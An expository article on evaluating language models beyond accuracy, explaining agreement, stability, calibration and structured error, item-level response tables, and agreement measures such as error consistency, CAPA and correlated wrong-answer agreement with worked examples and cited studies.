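# Measuring agreement, stability, calibration and structured error in language models

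## What accuracy leaves out and what a benchmark must record

Researchers usually judge a language model by running it on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) observes that most researchers then treat the score as if it were the ability itself, for example by taking a high score on mathematics problems as evidence of "mathematical reasoning".

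An item is one question or task in the benchmark, together with its reference answer. The answer key is the set of reference answers. A grader, which can be a person, a program or another language model, compares each response with the key and gives it a mark, normally 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Accuracy is the average of the marks, so 80 right answers out of 100 give an accuracy of 80%.

A model can give different answers to the same item on different runs. It writes its reply in tokens (words or parts of words), and at each step it computes a probability for every possible next token. Suppose an item offers options A to D, and the model gives them answer probabilities of 0.55, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. The software selects an option using a setting called the sampling temperature, $T$. It divides the model's raw scores $z_i$ by $T$ before turning them into probabilities, so that $p_i \propto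 e^{z_i/T}$. At $T = 1$ the probabilities are unchanged, and the software selects A in about 55 runs of 100. Lower temperatures favour the most probable option more strongly. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so it selects A on every run, just as it would if the model had given A a probability of 0.99.

Two models that each score 80 out of 100 have each made 20 errors, but their accuracy scores don't show how many of those errors they share. If both models failed on the same 20 items, consulting the second corrects none of the first model's errors. If their errors don't overlap at all, at least one model is right on every item. If their errors are independent, the chance that both miss a given item is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or about 4 shared errors in 100 items.

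### Equal accuracy, different answers

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) calculated how often each pair of models gave different answers to the questions in two multiple-choice benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions from 14 disciplines, and GPQA has 448 expert-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry.

| Pairs of models | MMLU-Pro | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 16–76% | 17–70% |
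| Pairs of comparable accuracy | 16–66% | 17–65% |
| Pairs in which both models exceed 60% accuracy | 16–38% | 17–32% |

The bottom row is the most informative. Two different wrong answers count as a disagreement here, so weak models, which give many wrong answers, easily reach high figures. Accuracy also limits disagreement, because two models can only differ where at least one of them is wrong. Two models that are each 60% accurate could disagree on at most 80% of the items, while two at 95% could disagree on at most 10%. The percentages therefore describe the models that Yang and Wang compared and don't carry over to newer models that get nearly everything right on the same tests.

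Yang and Wang conclude that the differences are systematic, because the prompts were fixed and the decoding was deterministic. That goes a little further than the data support. Deterministic decoding removes sampling randomness, but a model that gives B only slightly more probability than C will still answer B every time, and a slightly different wording might change its answer to C. With one run per item under one wording, we can't distinguish a stable difference between two models from near-ties that happened to fall differently.

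When researchers use models to label data, the models' errors can distort the findings. Yang and Wang reanalysed a randomised trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 first- and second-grade pupils in 30 American schools. Trained human raters had scored the pupils' argumentative essays, and the original analysis had found an effect of 0.44. Yang and Wang had eight language models score the same essays and kept the rest of the analysis the same. Every model produced a positive and statistically significant effect, but the estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, so the largest was 84% above the smallest. The estimate closest to the original came from a model whose scores had a correlation of 0.65 with the human scores, not from the model with the highest correlation (0.73).

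In the other re-analysis, the conclusion itself changed. A study of Russian state television had found that news reports were more likely to bring in Russian officials when the economic news was good than when it was bad, with a difference of about 0.24. Labels from two of the eight models reversed the sign of that difference. One of those two disagreed on half of the news fragments with a model that had reproduced the original finding. Neither re-analysis settles which labels were correct, since the original ones came from human raters and crowd workers, who also make mistakes. The eight models were also limited to ones with downloadable weights, some of them small. Still, the results show that the answer to a research question can depend on a choice of model that many researchers would regard as a technical detail.

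Yang and Wang show how this happens with a simulation in the same paper. They generated 10,000 imaginary patients, gave a drug a true effect of 1.0 on the chance of a side effect (the coefficient in a logistic regression), and simulated three labellers of the records. The first mislabelled 15% of the records at random, and the estimated effect was 0.62. The second was 93.6% accurate but missed a quarter of the side effects among treated patients and only 1% among the others, and the estimate fell to 0.37. The third was 93.8% accurate with the opposite slant, and the estimate rose to 1.43. The least accurate labeller therefore produced the estimate closest to the true effect, though only just. The error rates are invented, so the simulation doesn't show how often real models behave like this.

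### Four properties

Besides accuracy, a benchmark can measure four things that Yang and Wang raise when they discuss what scientific users need.

Agreement is the degree to which two models give the same answers, and in particular whether they fail on the same items. This matters when combining models, because a second model that checks the first is useful only if it catches errors the first one makes. Two accurate models will often agree even if their errors are unrelated, so a raw count of matching answers needs a correction for chance.

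Stability is the degree to which a model's result stays the same when nothing relevant has changed. Sampling stability concerns repeated runs of the identical prompt. Perturbation stability concerns changes to the input that should not change the correct answer, such as rewording the prompt or reordering the options, and it counts only the variation beyond what rerunning the identical prompt produces. Perturbation stability matters to someone about to deploy a model because users will not phrase their requests the way the benchmark does. *SCORE* (Nalbandyan, Shahbazyan and Bakhturina, 2025) ran open models five times on each MMLU-Pro question at a temperature of 0.7. The accuracy of the largest, Llama-3.1 405B, barely changed between runs, yet it gave the same answer all five times on only 73.4% of the questions. A stable model can also be inaccurate. The most consistent model in that test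 was the smallest, Qwen2-7B, and its accuracy was low.

Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and its rate of success. When a well-calibrated model attaches 80% confidence to a set of answers, 80% of them are right. A hospital or law firm relies on calibration when it lets a model handle the confident cases and sends the doubtful ones to a person. Calibration is separate from accuracy, since a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence is well calibrated, while one that is right 90% of the time and always reports 99% is overconfident.

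Structured error is error that repeats by direction, topic, type or subgroup instead of falling at random. Anyone repairing a model needs to find these patterns because they point to a cause. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues, 2023) cites a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time.

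*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) tested 30 models on 16 core tasks and aimed to measure accuracy, calibration, robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency on each task. It covered 98 of the 112 combinations of task and measure. Accuracy alone would have missed some of the findings. One model had the third-best accuracy on a reading test, 72.6%, but dropped to 38.9% when the team added typos and similar disturbances to the input. More accurate models were worse calibrated on one commonsense test but better calibrated on a science test.

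HELM did not measure agreement between models, and Nalbandyan and colleagues point out that its robustness tests covered little more than typos and other character-level changes. Volunteers have maintained the software since June 1, 2026, and its leaderboards will get no new evaluations, according to HELM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*. HELM's raw data may remain useful longer than its scores, because the team published every prompt and completion. Yang and Wang took the GPQA answers for their comparison from these records.

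### The response table

One record can serve all four properties, provided that the people running the benchmark plan it before they start. The response table has a row for every answer that any model gives. An invented extract, for an item whose correct answer is B, looks like this:

| Item | Model | Wording | Repeat | Answer | Confidence | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | M1 | original | 1 | B | 0.90 | 1 |
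| 17 | M1 | original | 2 | B | 0.85 | 1 |
| 17 | M1 | reworded | 1 | D | 0.80 | 0 |
| 17 | M2 | original | 1 | D | 0.95 | 0 |

Comparing rows that differ only in the model measures agreement between models. Comparing rows that differ only in the repeat measures sampling stability, and comparing rows that differ in the wording measures perturbation stability, after accounting for variation between repeats. Comparing confidence with marks measures calibration. Looking for structured error also requires sorting the marks by a description of each item (its topic, its type, the group of people it concerns).

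The table grows quickly because every item is paired with every model, wording and repeat. With 500 items, 5 models, 4 wordings and 5 repeats, it has 50,000 rows. Nalbandyan and colleagues used 24 answers per MMLU-Pro question from each model, from nine wordings, ten arrangements of the options and five repeats. They dropped a tenth wording because it lowered every model's accuracy, and they repeated only one wording to save computation.

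A benchmark should store each answer as well as its mark, because marks are often wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into three kinds: the model erred, the grader rejected a correct answer, or the problem or its reference solution was defective. *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a benchmark whose grading system marked "5 dollars" and "$5.00" as wrong because the reference answer was "$5". *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds ambiguous questions, where the answer key allows for only one of several reasonable readings.

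Invalid questions are not rare. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review in which their share ranged from 2% in the mathematics part of MMLU, the predecessor of MMLU-Pro, to 42% in GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A team that kept the models' answers can correct the key and mark everything again in minutes. Otherwise it has to rerun the models, if the providers still offer them. The original answers are also needed to measure agreement, since two models marked 0 on the same question may have made different mistakes.

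Each row also needs the exact text sent to the model, the model's version, the service or software that ran it, the temperature and the grader. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which describes a project to build a common format and public store for evaluation results, reports that different evaluation programs gave LLaMA 65B scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on MMLU. The paper also reports rerunning three models on fourteen HELM benchmarks and comparing the scores item by item. On one benchmark the comparison was impossible because the order of the data rows had changed, so the same recipe picked different items. On another, the official record for one model contained only empty responses, all marked 0, while the rerun produced real ones. On a test of factual recall, about 92% of the scores matched, which is roughly what random sampling would lead one to expect. Identifying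 items by their content instead of their position in a file guards against the reordering problem, and the empty responses can be detected only if the record includes the responses themselves.

### Why published totals cannot replace it

An accuracy score is a sum over the last column of the table, and readers cannot recover the individual results from it. There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to get 80 items right out of 100. Two models with published scores of 80 could share any number of errors from 0 to 20, and the scores also give no information about confidence or repeats.

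Most researchers nevertheless publish totals. Burnell and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences reported their evaluation results in full. Reporting has improved since then, but unevenly. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which covers 101,843 results from 5,816 models, reports that readers still cannot reliably trace an overall claim to the evidence for it. Batzner and colleagues collected results from 31 reporting formats and found that, averaged across formats, 23% of results included the temperature. The lack of detailed data also limits other research. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a single statistical model to scores from many benchmarks. It had to use averages because item-level data did not exist for many of them, so splitting a benchmark arbitrarily in two would double its weight.

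*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that item-level release should become the norm, and presents OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million responses to over 160,000 items. OpenEval's format stores the original item separately from the text the model received, and allows several scores for one response. One example uses a set of puzzles meant to test simple deduction, in which the answer is always an animal. When the researchers grouped the items by which models tended to get them right, nearly all the "wolf" items fell together, and so did all the "sheep" items. The models' results apparently differed partly because some models favoured certain animals, which an overall score could not have shown. Qian, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark²*, use item-level results for another check, counting the items that a larger model fails and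 a smaller one from the same family gets right.

The main objection to release is contamination. Once test questions are public, developers may train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores mean less. The paper behind OpenEval proposes holding some items back, restricting access to registered researchers, or publishing after a delay, but acknowledges that nobody has yet established how well such safeguards work. The objection applies less to the response table than to the questions. An outsider can compute agreement, stability and calibration from item numbers, answer letters, confidence values and marks, but needs the question text to audit the key and usually to make sense of a pattern in the errors.

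The extra work is a weaker objection, because the responses already exist by the time anyone computes a score and only need to be converted, checked and uploaded. Burnell and colleagues mention another obstacle, many researchers' fear that others will find flaws in their systems or publish from their data first. They suggest that journals and conferences add the release of item-level results to their reporting guidelines, and that funders make it a condition of funding.

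## Computing agreement between two models

Any measure of agreement starts by lining up two models' rows in the response table, question by question. Suppose that models A and B answer the same 100 questions, each with four options. A gets 80 right, B gets 70 right, and their marks line up like this:

| | B right | B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A right | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| A wrong | 5 | 15 | 20 |
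| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

On the 15 questions that both models miss, they choose the same wrong option 9 times and different wrong options 6 times. These invented numbers are enough to compute all the measures below.

### Raw agreement

The two models give the same answer to 74 questions (65 that both get right and 9 where both choose the same wrong option), so their raw agreement is 74%. Yang and Wang's disagreement rate is 100% minus this figure, which would be 26% here. Comparing marks (right or wrong) instead of answers gives 80% agreement, because both models are right or both are wrong on 80 questions.

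Neither percentage means much unless we know how accurate the models are. If two models are each 90% accurate and their errors are independent, both will be right on 81% of questions (0.9 × 0.9) and both wrong on 1% (0.1 × 0.1), so their marks will match on 82%. If each is 50% accurate, the same calculation gives 50%. A match rate of 80% is therefore slightly below chance for the first pair and far above it for the second.

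### Error consistency

In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) dealt with this problem by subtracting the overlap that accuracy alone would produce. They wanted to know whether image-recognition networks work the way human vision does. Accuracy couldn't settle that, since two systems can reach the same score with very different strategies. Systems that share a strategy should at least misclassify the same images, but matching errors don't prove that the strategy is shared. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that use different algorithms and still return identical lists.

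The calculation needs only the marks. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two accuracies, and let $c_{obs}$ be the share of questions on which the marks match. If the errors were unrelated, the expected share would be

$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

and error consistency is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

This is the correction in Cohen's kappa, which social scientists use to compare people who rate the same material. In the example, $c_{exp}$ is 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, so $\kappa$ is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47. The models' overlap is therefore 47% of the way from chance overlap to complete overlap. They miss 15 questions in common, whereas two unrelated models with the same accuracies would miss about 6 in common. A $\kappa$ of 0 means the errors overlap as much as unrelated errors would, and a negative value means they overlap less.

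The ordinary correlation between the two columns of marks is 0.49, and it measures nearly the same thing as error consistency. The two measures are equal when the models are equally accurate. When the models differ in accuracy, error consistency is closer to zero, because the difference shrinks it somewhat more. Geirhos and colleagues left correlation out, citing earlier statistical work that found it unsuitable as a measure of agreement.

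### Error agreement

Error consistency does not depend on which wrong answers the models gave. Two models that failed on exactly the same 20 questions would score 1 even if they never chose the same wrong option. This matters when someone compares two models' answers to catch mistakes. If the answers differ, at least one is wrong and a person can look into it, but a shared wrong answer goes unnoticed.

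Error agreement is the probability that two models give the same wrong answer, given that both are wrong. In the example it is 9/15 = 0.60. Models that picked at random among the three wrong options would match a third of the time, so 0.60 looks high. But this estimate uses only 15 questions, and more accurate models would have even fewer questions that both got wrong. Error agreement also doesn't measure how often the models fail together. Two models that fail together on only 2 of 1,000 questions, with the same wrong answer both times, have an error agreement of 1.

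### CAPA

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, combined the two ideas in a measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It keeps the form of the kappa correction, but two models agree on a question only if they choose the same option. With "hard" answers, meaning that we know only which option each model chose, the observed agreement is the raw agreement of 0.74. For questions with $k$ options, the chance term is

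$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)\,\frac{1}{k-1}$$

(If the number of options varies, the last factor is the average of $1/(k-1)$ over the questions.) In the example this gives 0.56 + 0.06/3 = 0.58, and CAPA is (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.38. The score is lower than the error consistency of 0.47 because the 6 questions with different wrong answers count as disagreements under CAPA. With two options there is only one wrong answer, so the two measures are identical.

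The chance term assumes that errors spread evenly over the wrong options. Cohen's kappa usually uses how often each model picks A, B, C or D instead. That suits medical diagnoses, which mean the same thing for every patient, but not multiple-choice options. A benchmark can shuffle the options of any question, so "option B" has no consistent meaning across questions.

Goel and colleagues also keep the two models' accuracies separate, whereas Scott's pi, a related measure, pools them. Suppose one pair of models has accuracies of 20% and 80%, another pair has accuracies of 50% each, and both pairs agree on half of a set of two-option questions. Scott's pi is 0 for both pairs. Keeping the accuracies separate raises the first pair's score to 0.26, because its models would agree on only 32% of the questions by chance.

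When the models' answer probabilities are available, CAPA can use them in place of the chosen options. The observed agreement then becomes

$$c_{obs} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\, p_2(o \mid x)$$

where $x$ runs over the $N$ questions and $o$ over the options of each. This is the probability that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. In the chance term, the average probability on the correct option takes the place of accuracy.

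Probabilities are useful because the chosen options alone can make two models look less or more alike than they are. If one model splits its probability 0.49 to 0.51 between two options and another splits it 0.51 to 0.49, they choose different options although their probabilities are almost identical. Models with splits of 0.99 to 0.01 and 0.51 to 0.49 choose the same option, although one is nearly certain and the other nearly indifferent. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions and two options, in which the first model gives option A probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and the second gives it 0.7 and 0.6. Both models choose A both times, which is right once and wrong once, so their error consistency is 1, but their CAPA is only 0.21.

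However, the probabilistic version of CAPA depends on the models' confidence as well as their similarity. Suppose a model always gives the correct option a probability of 0.55 and the wrong ones 0.25, 0.15 and 0.05. If it is compared with an exact copy of itself, the observed agreement is 0.39, the chance term is 0.37, and CAPA is 0.03. This score accurately reflects that answers drawn at random from the two models would match barely more often than chance, but it would badly mislead someone who wanted to know whether the models were the same. Goel and colleagues show that CAPA approaches 1 only as the models become certain of their answers. A report should therefore state which version it used, and shouldn't compare probabilistic scores for some pairs with hard-answer scores for others.

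### Correlated wrong-answer agreement

CAPA and error consistency both count shared right answers, which make up 65 of the 74 matches in the example. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, wanted to predict which models would fail together, so they measured only shared failure. Their correlated wrong-answer agreement (CWA) is the share of questions on which both models choose the same wrong answer, out of those that at least one model gets wrong. In the example, at least one model is wrong on 35 questions and both choose the same wrong answer on 9, so CWA is 9/35 = 0.26.

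CWA is exactly the product of two factors:

$$\text{CWA} = J \times E = \frac{15}{35} \times \frac{9}{15} = \frac{9}{35}$$

Joint failure, $J$, is the share of questions that both models miss, out of those that at least one misses. $E$ is the error agreement defined above. Pairs with the same CWA can differ considerably in $J$ and $E$. One pair might seldom fail on the same questions but always choose the same wrong answer when it does. Another might fail together most of the time but usually choose different wrong answers. When the answers differ, a user who compares them can see that at least one is wrong.

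Tieman and Markou ran each model five times on each question and compared every run of one model with every run of the other, giving up to 25 pairings per question. Suppose that on one question model A gives the wrong answer C three times and the right answer twice, while model B gives C once, D once and the right answer three times. Both are right in 2 × 3 = 6 pairings, so 19 have at least one error, and both models answer C in 3 of those 19. If we kept only each model's most common answer, A would count as wrong and B as right, and we would miss the error they share. For a whole benchmark, Tieman and Markou add up each of these two counts over all questions before dividing the shared errors by the pairings with at least one error.

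The measures answer different questions and need different columns of the response table:

| Measure | Example | Question it answers | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.74 | How often do the models give the same answer? | Answers |
| Error consistency | 0.47 | Do they fail on the same questions more than their accuracies imply? | Marks |
| Correlation of marks | 0.49 | Nearly the same, with a smaller penalty for unequal accuracy | Marks |
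| Error agreement | 0.60 | When both are wrong, how often do they give the same wrong answer? | Answers and marks |
| CAPA, hard answers | 0.38 | Do they give the same answers more than their accuracies and evenly spread errors imply? | Answers and marks |
| Joint failure | 0.43 | When at least one is wrong, how often are both wrong? | Marks |
| CWA | 0.26 | When at least one is wrong, how often would comparing answers fail to reveal it? | Answers and marks |

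CWA is the closest measure to what someone needs when choosing a second model as a check. However, it is symmetric, and the value of a check usually depends on which model is checking the other. If B checks A, the relevant figure is the share of A's errors that B repeats, which is 9 of 20, or 45%. If A checks B, it is 9 of 30, or 30%. Both figures can be calculated from the same table of counts, so the counts are worth publishing.

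### Choosing a chance baseline

Wrong options in a multiple-choice question are rarely equally tempting, although CAPA assumes that errors are spread evenly across them. Question writers try to include plausible mistakes, such as the result of a common arithmetic slip, and two models can both choose the same one without being unusually similar. Tieman and Markou found that the wrong answers of two different models coincide up to 3.2 times as often as $1/(k-1)$, the rate an even spread over $k-1$ wrong options would give.

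They estimated the baseline from other models instead. Their panel had 38 models. For each pair, they took the wrong answers of the other 36 and calculated, question by question, how often two of those answers matched. With $\bar{h}$ as the average of these matching rates and $e_1$ and $e_2$ as the pair's error rates, the expected CWA is

$$\text{CWA}_{exp} = \frac{e_1 e_2}{e_1 + e_2 - e_1 e_2}\,\bar{h}$$

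and the kappa correction then turns the observed value into a score with 0 at chance. The fraction is the joint failure one would expect from unrelated errors, 0.06/0.44 = 0.14 in the example.

Suppose the other models' wrong answers match 60% of the time on these questions. The corrected CWA is then 0.19, compared with 0.22 under an even spread. Error agreement changes much more. With the same correction, it falls from 0.40 under an even spread to 0 under the estimated baseline, because A and B choose the same wrong options exactly as often as other models do. The remaining CWA of 0.19 therefore comes entirely from A and B failing on the same questions. The formula treats every question as equally hard, so it does not remove overlap that arises because some questions are hard for all models.

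In the example, the estimated baseline would lower CAPA only from 0.38 to 0.36, because both models are wrong on just 15 questions. The choice of baseline matters more on difficult benchmarks. Two models with 30% accuracy on four-option questions would agree by chance on 25% of them if wrong answers were spread evenly across the options, and on 38% if their answers matched 60% of the time when both were wrong. If the models did agree on 38%, CAPA would be about 0.17 with the 25% baseline and 0 with the 38% baseline.

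The choice of corrected score has little effect on the ranking of model pairs. Tieman and Markou computed both scores on eight multiple-choice benchmarks and found almost the same order, with rank correlations from 0.93 to 1.00. CAPA was consistently higher, so the choice does matter to anyone who reads a positive score as evidence of unusual similarity.

An estimated baseline requires a panel of other models that make enough mistakes, and the scores can shift whenever the panel changes. The baseline also includes any errors the whole panel shares, so if every model has the same misconception, two models that both repeat it will look no more alike than chance. This is the worst case for someone relying on one model to check another, and the uncorrected CWA would still reveal it. A benchmark should also report the uncorrected value and list the models used for the baseline.

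### Unequal accuracies and perfect models

Subtracting chance overlap doesn't make error consistency independent of accuracy. If A makes 20 errors and B makes 30, at least 10 of B's errors can't be shared. The highest possible score is

$$\kappa_{max} = 1 - \frac{|p_1 - p_2|}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

which is 0.74 in the example. For models with accuracies of 95% and 60% it is only 0.15, even if the weaker model misses every question that the stronger one misses. A low score between a strong and a weak model may therefore reflect nothing more than the gap between them. The lower end has limits too. If A and B had no errors in common, they would score −0.32, and only two models with exactly 50% accuracy can reach −1. Where negative scores matter, Goel and colleagues suggest rescaling them by the lowest agreement that the accuracies allow.

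If only one model is perfect, error consistency is 0 whatever errors the other makes, because the observed and expected overlaps both equal the other model's accuracy. If both are perfect, the formula divides zero by zero. Hard-answer CAPA behaves the same way. This is a growing problem because the best models now get nearly everything right on many older benchmarks. A 0 here is not evidence that the models would fail independently on harder questions.

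Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) interpret the score more concretely in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*. If two models are equally accurate, and one copies the other's result, right or wrong, on a fraction $p_{copy}$ of the questions and answers the rest independently, their error consistency equals $p_{copy}$. For such models, a score of 0.47 is what we would see if one copied the other on 47% of the questions. The copying is a statistical description and needn't correspond to anything that happened in training.

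With unequal accuracies, a second factor comes in:

$$\kappa = p_{copy} \times \frac{2p_1(1-p_1)}{1-c_{exp}}$$

Here $p_1$ is the accuracy of the model being copied. If B copies A in the example, the factor is 0.32/0.38 = 0.84 and the copying probability is 0.56. If A copies B, the factor is 0.42/0.38 = 1.11 and the probability is 0.43. The copying probability for a score of 0.47 therefore depends on which model copies the other.

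The factor equals 1 whenever the reference is right on exactly half the questions. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models with people on a test where the people get half the answers right. Otherwise a model can appear less human just because it is more accurate. For practical reasons, they also recommend aiming for accuracies of about 75%, and no more than 90%. A test can't meet both targets for the same group of people, so its designers have to choose between a score they can interpret exactly and an easier test.

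### Uncertainty in the score

Researchers have often reported error consistency without a margin of error. Klein and colleagues show how to add one by bootstrapping, which uses the existing data to imitate repeated experiments. The computer draws $N$ questions at random from the original $N$ with replacement, so some questions appear several times and others not at all. It keeps the two models' marks for each question together, recalculates $\kappa$, and repeats this thousands of times. The range of the middle 95% of these $\kappa$ values is the 95% confidence interval.

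The intervals are wide. For the worked example, a standard approximation gives an interval of about 0.28 to 0.67. Klein and colleagues used the copying model to simulate pairs with a true score of 0.5, and found that the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials (a trial is one response to one image or question). That is roughly the gap earlier research had found between people and image-recognition models. As a rule of thumb, Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per model.

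Small samples also bias the average score downward when accuracy is very high or very low. In some resampled sets, one model is then always right or always wrong, and each of those sets scores 0.

They also provide a test of whether a score differs from 0. The test uses the two models' marks to draw plausible accuracies for them, simulates pairs of models with those accuracies and unrelated errors, and calculates $\kappa$ for each pair. The p-value is the share of simulated scores at least as far from 0 as the real one. The test only assesses whether the two models' errors are independent. Finding out whether model A is more similar to B than to C requires an interval for the difference between the two scores.

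Klein and colleagues then re-examined two well-known rankings of image-recognition models. Model-VS-Human, published in 2021, compared 52 models with people on images distorted in 17 ways. Typically four to six people saw each set of images, and each level of distortion had between 160 and 640 images. The benchmark averages error consistency over people, then over levels of distortion, then over types of distortion. Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the whole calculation 10,000 times and confirmed the benchmark's main conclusion that people were more consistent with each other than any model was with them. The differences between models were much less certain, and each model's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking.

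The overall order was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.88 between the original ranking and the resampled ones. Tau is the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, so a tau of 0.88 means that two models have a 94% chance of keeping their order. Klein and colleagues misread it as an 88% chance.

The other ranking was Brain-Score, which grades models on their resemblance to the brain and includes error consistency with people among its tests. Brain-Score had not kept the models' individual answers, so Klein and colleagues could not bootstrap them. Instead, they simulated answers with the copying model, using an assumed accuracy for each model. The top model stood out, but any of the other models in the top ten could have been second.

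The rankings concerned images, but the warning applies equally to language models. Klein and colleagues note that their bootstrap also works for measures such as CAPA. Error agreement needs even more caution because it is computed only on the questions that both models miss.

### Free-text answers

When models answer in free text instead of choosing from multiple-choice options, someone has to decide whether "the 1840s" and "around 1845" are the same answer. Error agreement, CAPA and CWA depend directly on this decision, whereas error consistency and joint failure need only to have each answer marked right or wrong. Suppose the 100 questions in the example had asked for written answers, and a strict text comparison found 9 shared wrong answers while a more lenient reader found 12. Error agreement would be 0.60 with the strict comparison and 0.80 with the lenient one, but error consistency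 would be 0.47 with both.

For short answers that a grader can check against a reference, Goel and colleagues recommend a version of CAPA that counts exact matches. Because the number of possible answers is unlimited, this version sets the chance of matching wrong answers to zero. The chance term is then just $p_1p_2$, and the example would score (0.74 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) = 0.41. The zero-chance assumption is doubtful for calculations, where two models can easily reach the same wrong number by dropping the same minus sign. CWA with a baseline from other models handles this better, because it needs only a rule for when two answers match.

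Many requests have no reference answer at all. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, studied requests such as "Write a metaphor about time". They took 100 open-ended requests from a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had each of 25 models respond 50 times to each one. To compare the responses they used embeddings. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that texts with related meanings tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. The similarity of two texts is the cosine of the angle between their vectors $u$ and $v$:

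$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\,\lVert v \rVert}$$

The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Random pairs of responses from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Jiang and colleagues also picked out the 50 most similar responses to each request, which came from about 8 models on average. If each model had a distinct way of answering, all 50 would come from one model. The researchers conclude that models converge on similar ideas, an effect they call the Artificial Hivemind.

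Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the random pairs are the wrong comparison. Those pairs are responses to different requests, which share no topic, vocabulary or format, so almost any two sensible responses to the same request will be more alike. A fairer comparison uses responses to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that likens time to a river and one that likens it to a thief. Jiang and colleagues call the random pairs only a reference for the scale, and their paper is more cautious than the passages its critics quote.

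Schaeffer and colleagues looked for such pairs in responses from 43 of the original study's models. They grouped the responses by idea in two ways, by clustering their embeddings and by having a language model read the text. The typical similarity between different ideas was 0.72 by the first method and 0.70 by the second, close to the lowest values that Jiang and colleagues had found between models. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, which Jiang and colleagues had treated as a sign of heavy repetition.

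They also tested how well embedding similarity identifies responses that share an idea. When they compared a pair that shared an idea with a pair that didn't, the first pair had the higher similarity score about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A score of 0.8 can therefore come from a shared idea, or only from a shared topic, length and style.

The effect remains despite the criticism. Pairs of responses in Jiang and colleagues' data exceeded a cosine similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did. A language model labelled what each of 2,150 metaphors compared time to, and 90% of them involved a river. These labels show the agreement more clearly than any cosine does. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither team measured how often people would do so in response to the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a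 small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of the responses they had paid people to write.

The count of 8 models is hard to interpret for a similar reason. If the models were interchangeable, 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22 of the 25. The observed count lies between that and the minimum of one, and nobody knows what count a truly diverse set of models would produce.

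Embedding similarity is also a poor substitute for a measure of shared errors. Tieman and Markou measured the similarity of 38 models' responses to open-ended requests, then checked whether more similar pairs more often gave the same wrong answers on ten benchmarks with definite answers. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was close to zero (−0.02, with an interval from −0.11 to 0.07). Two stronger embedding models gave a slight relationship in the expected direction.

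A language model can also judge whether two responses match, and this worked reasonably well for the metaphors. Schaeffer and colleagues warn that such judges are biased towards text that resembles their own and that their ratings shift with the wording of the instructions. They propose collecting people's judgements of which responses mean the same thing, testing which automatic measure best matches those judgements, and using the results to set the threshold for "the same". An earlier team did some of this by training a classifier on human judgements. In the same kind of two-pair comparison, the classifier was right 81% of the time on responses not used in training.

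## Reading agreement: shared errors, shared difficulty and wrong consensus

Language models from different companies often give the same wrong answer to the same question. Two studies from 2025 showed this in models that have since been replaced. Studies from 2026 mostly examine how much of the overlap comes from the questions rather than the models, and how much it weakens panels of models and checks of one model by another.

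### Findings on earlier models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from more than 350 models. On the 14,042 MMLU questions in HELM's records, the average error agreement among 71 models was 0.60, compared with 1/3 if models chose at random among the three wrong options. On MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options, the average among 349 models was 0.42, compared with 0.13 for random choice.

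More accurate models agreed more on their errors. In a regression on the HELM pairs, raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation added about 0.14 to their error agreement, while coming from the same company added only 0.02. On MMLU-Pro, the accuracy effect was smaller (0.05), and a shared company and a shared architecture each added about 0.07. One HELM pair, a Google model and one from the company Writer, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two, but such high agreement suggests that some apparently separate models on a leaderboard are closely related.

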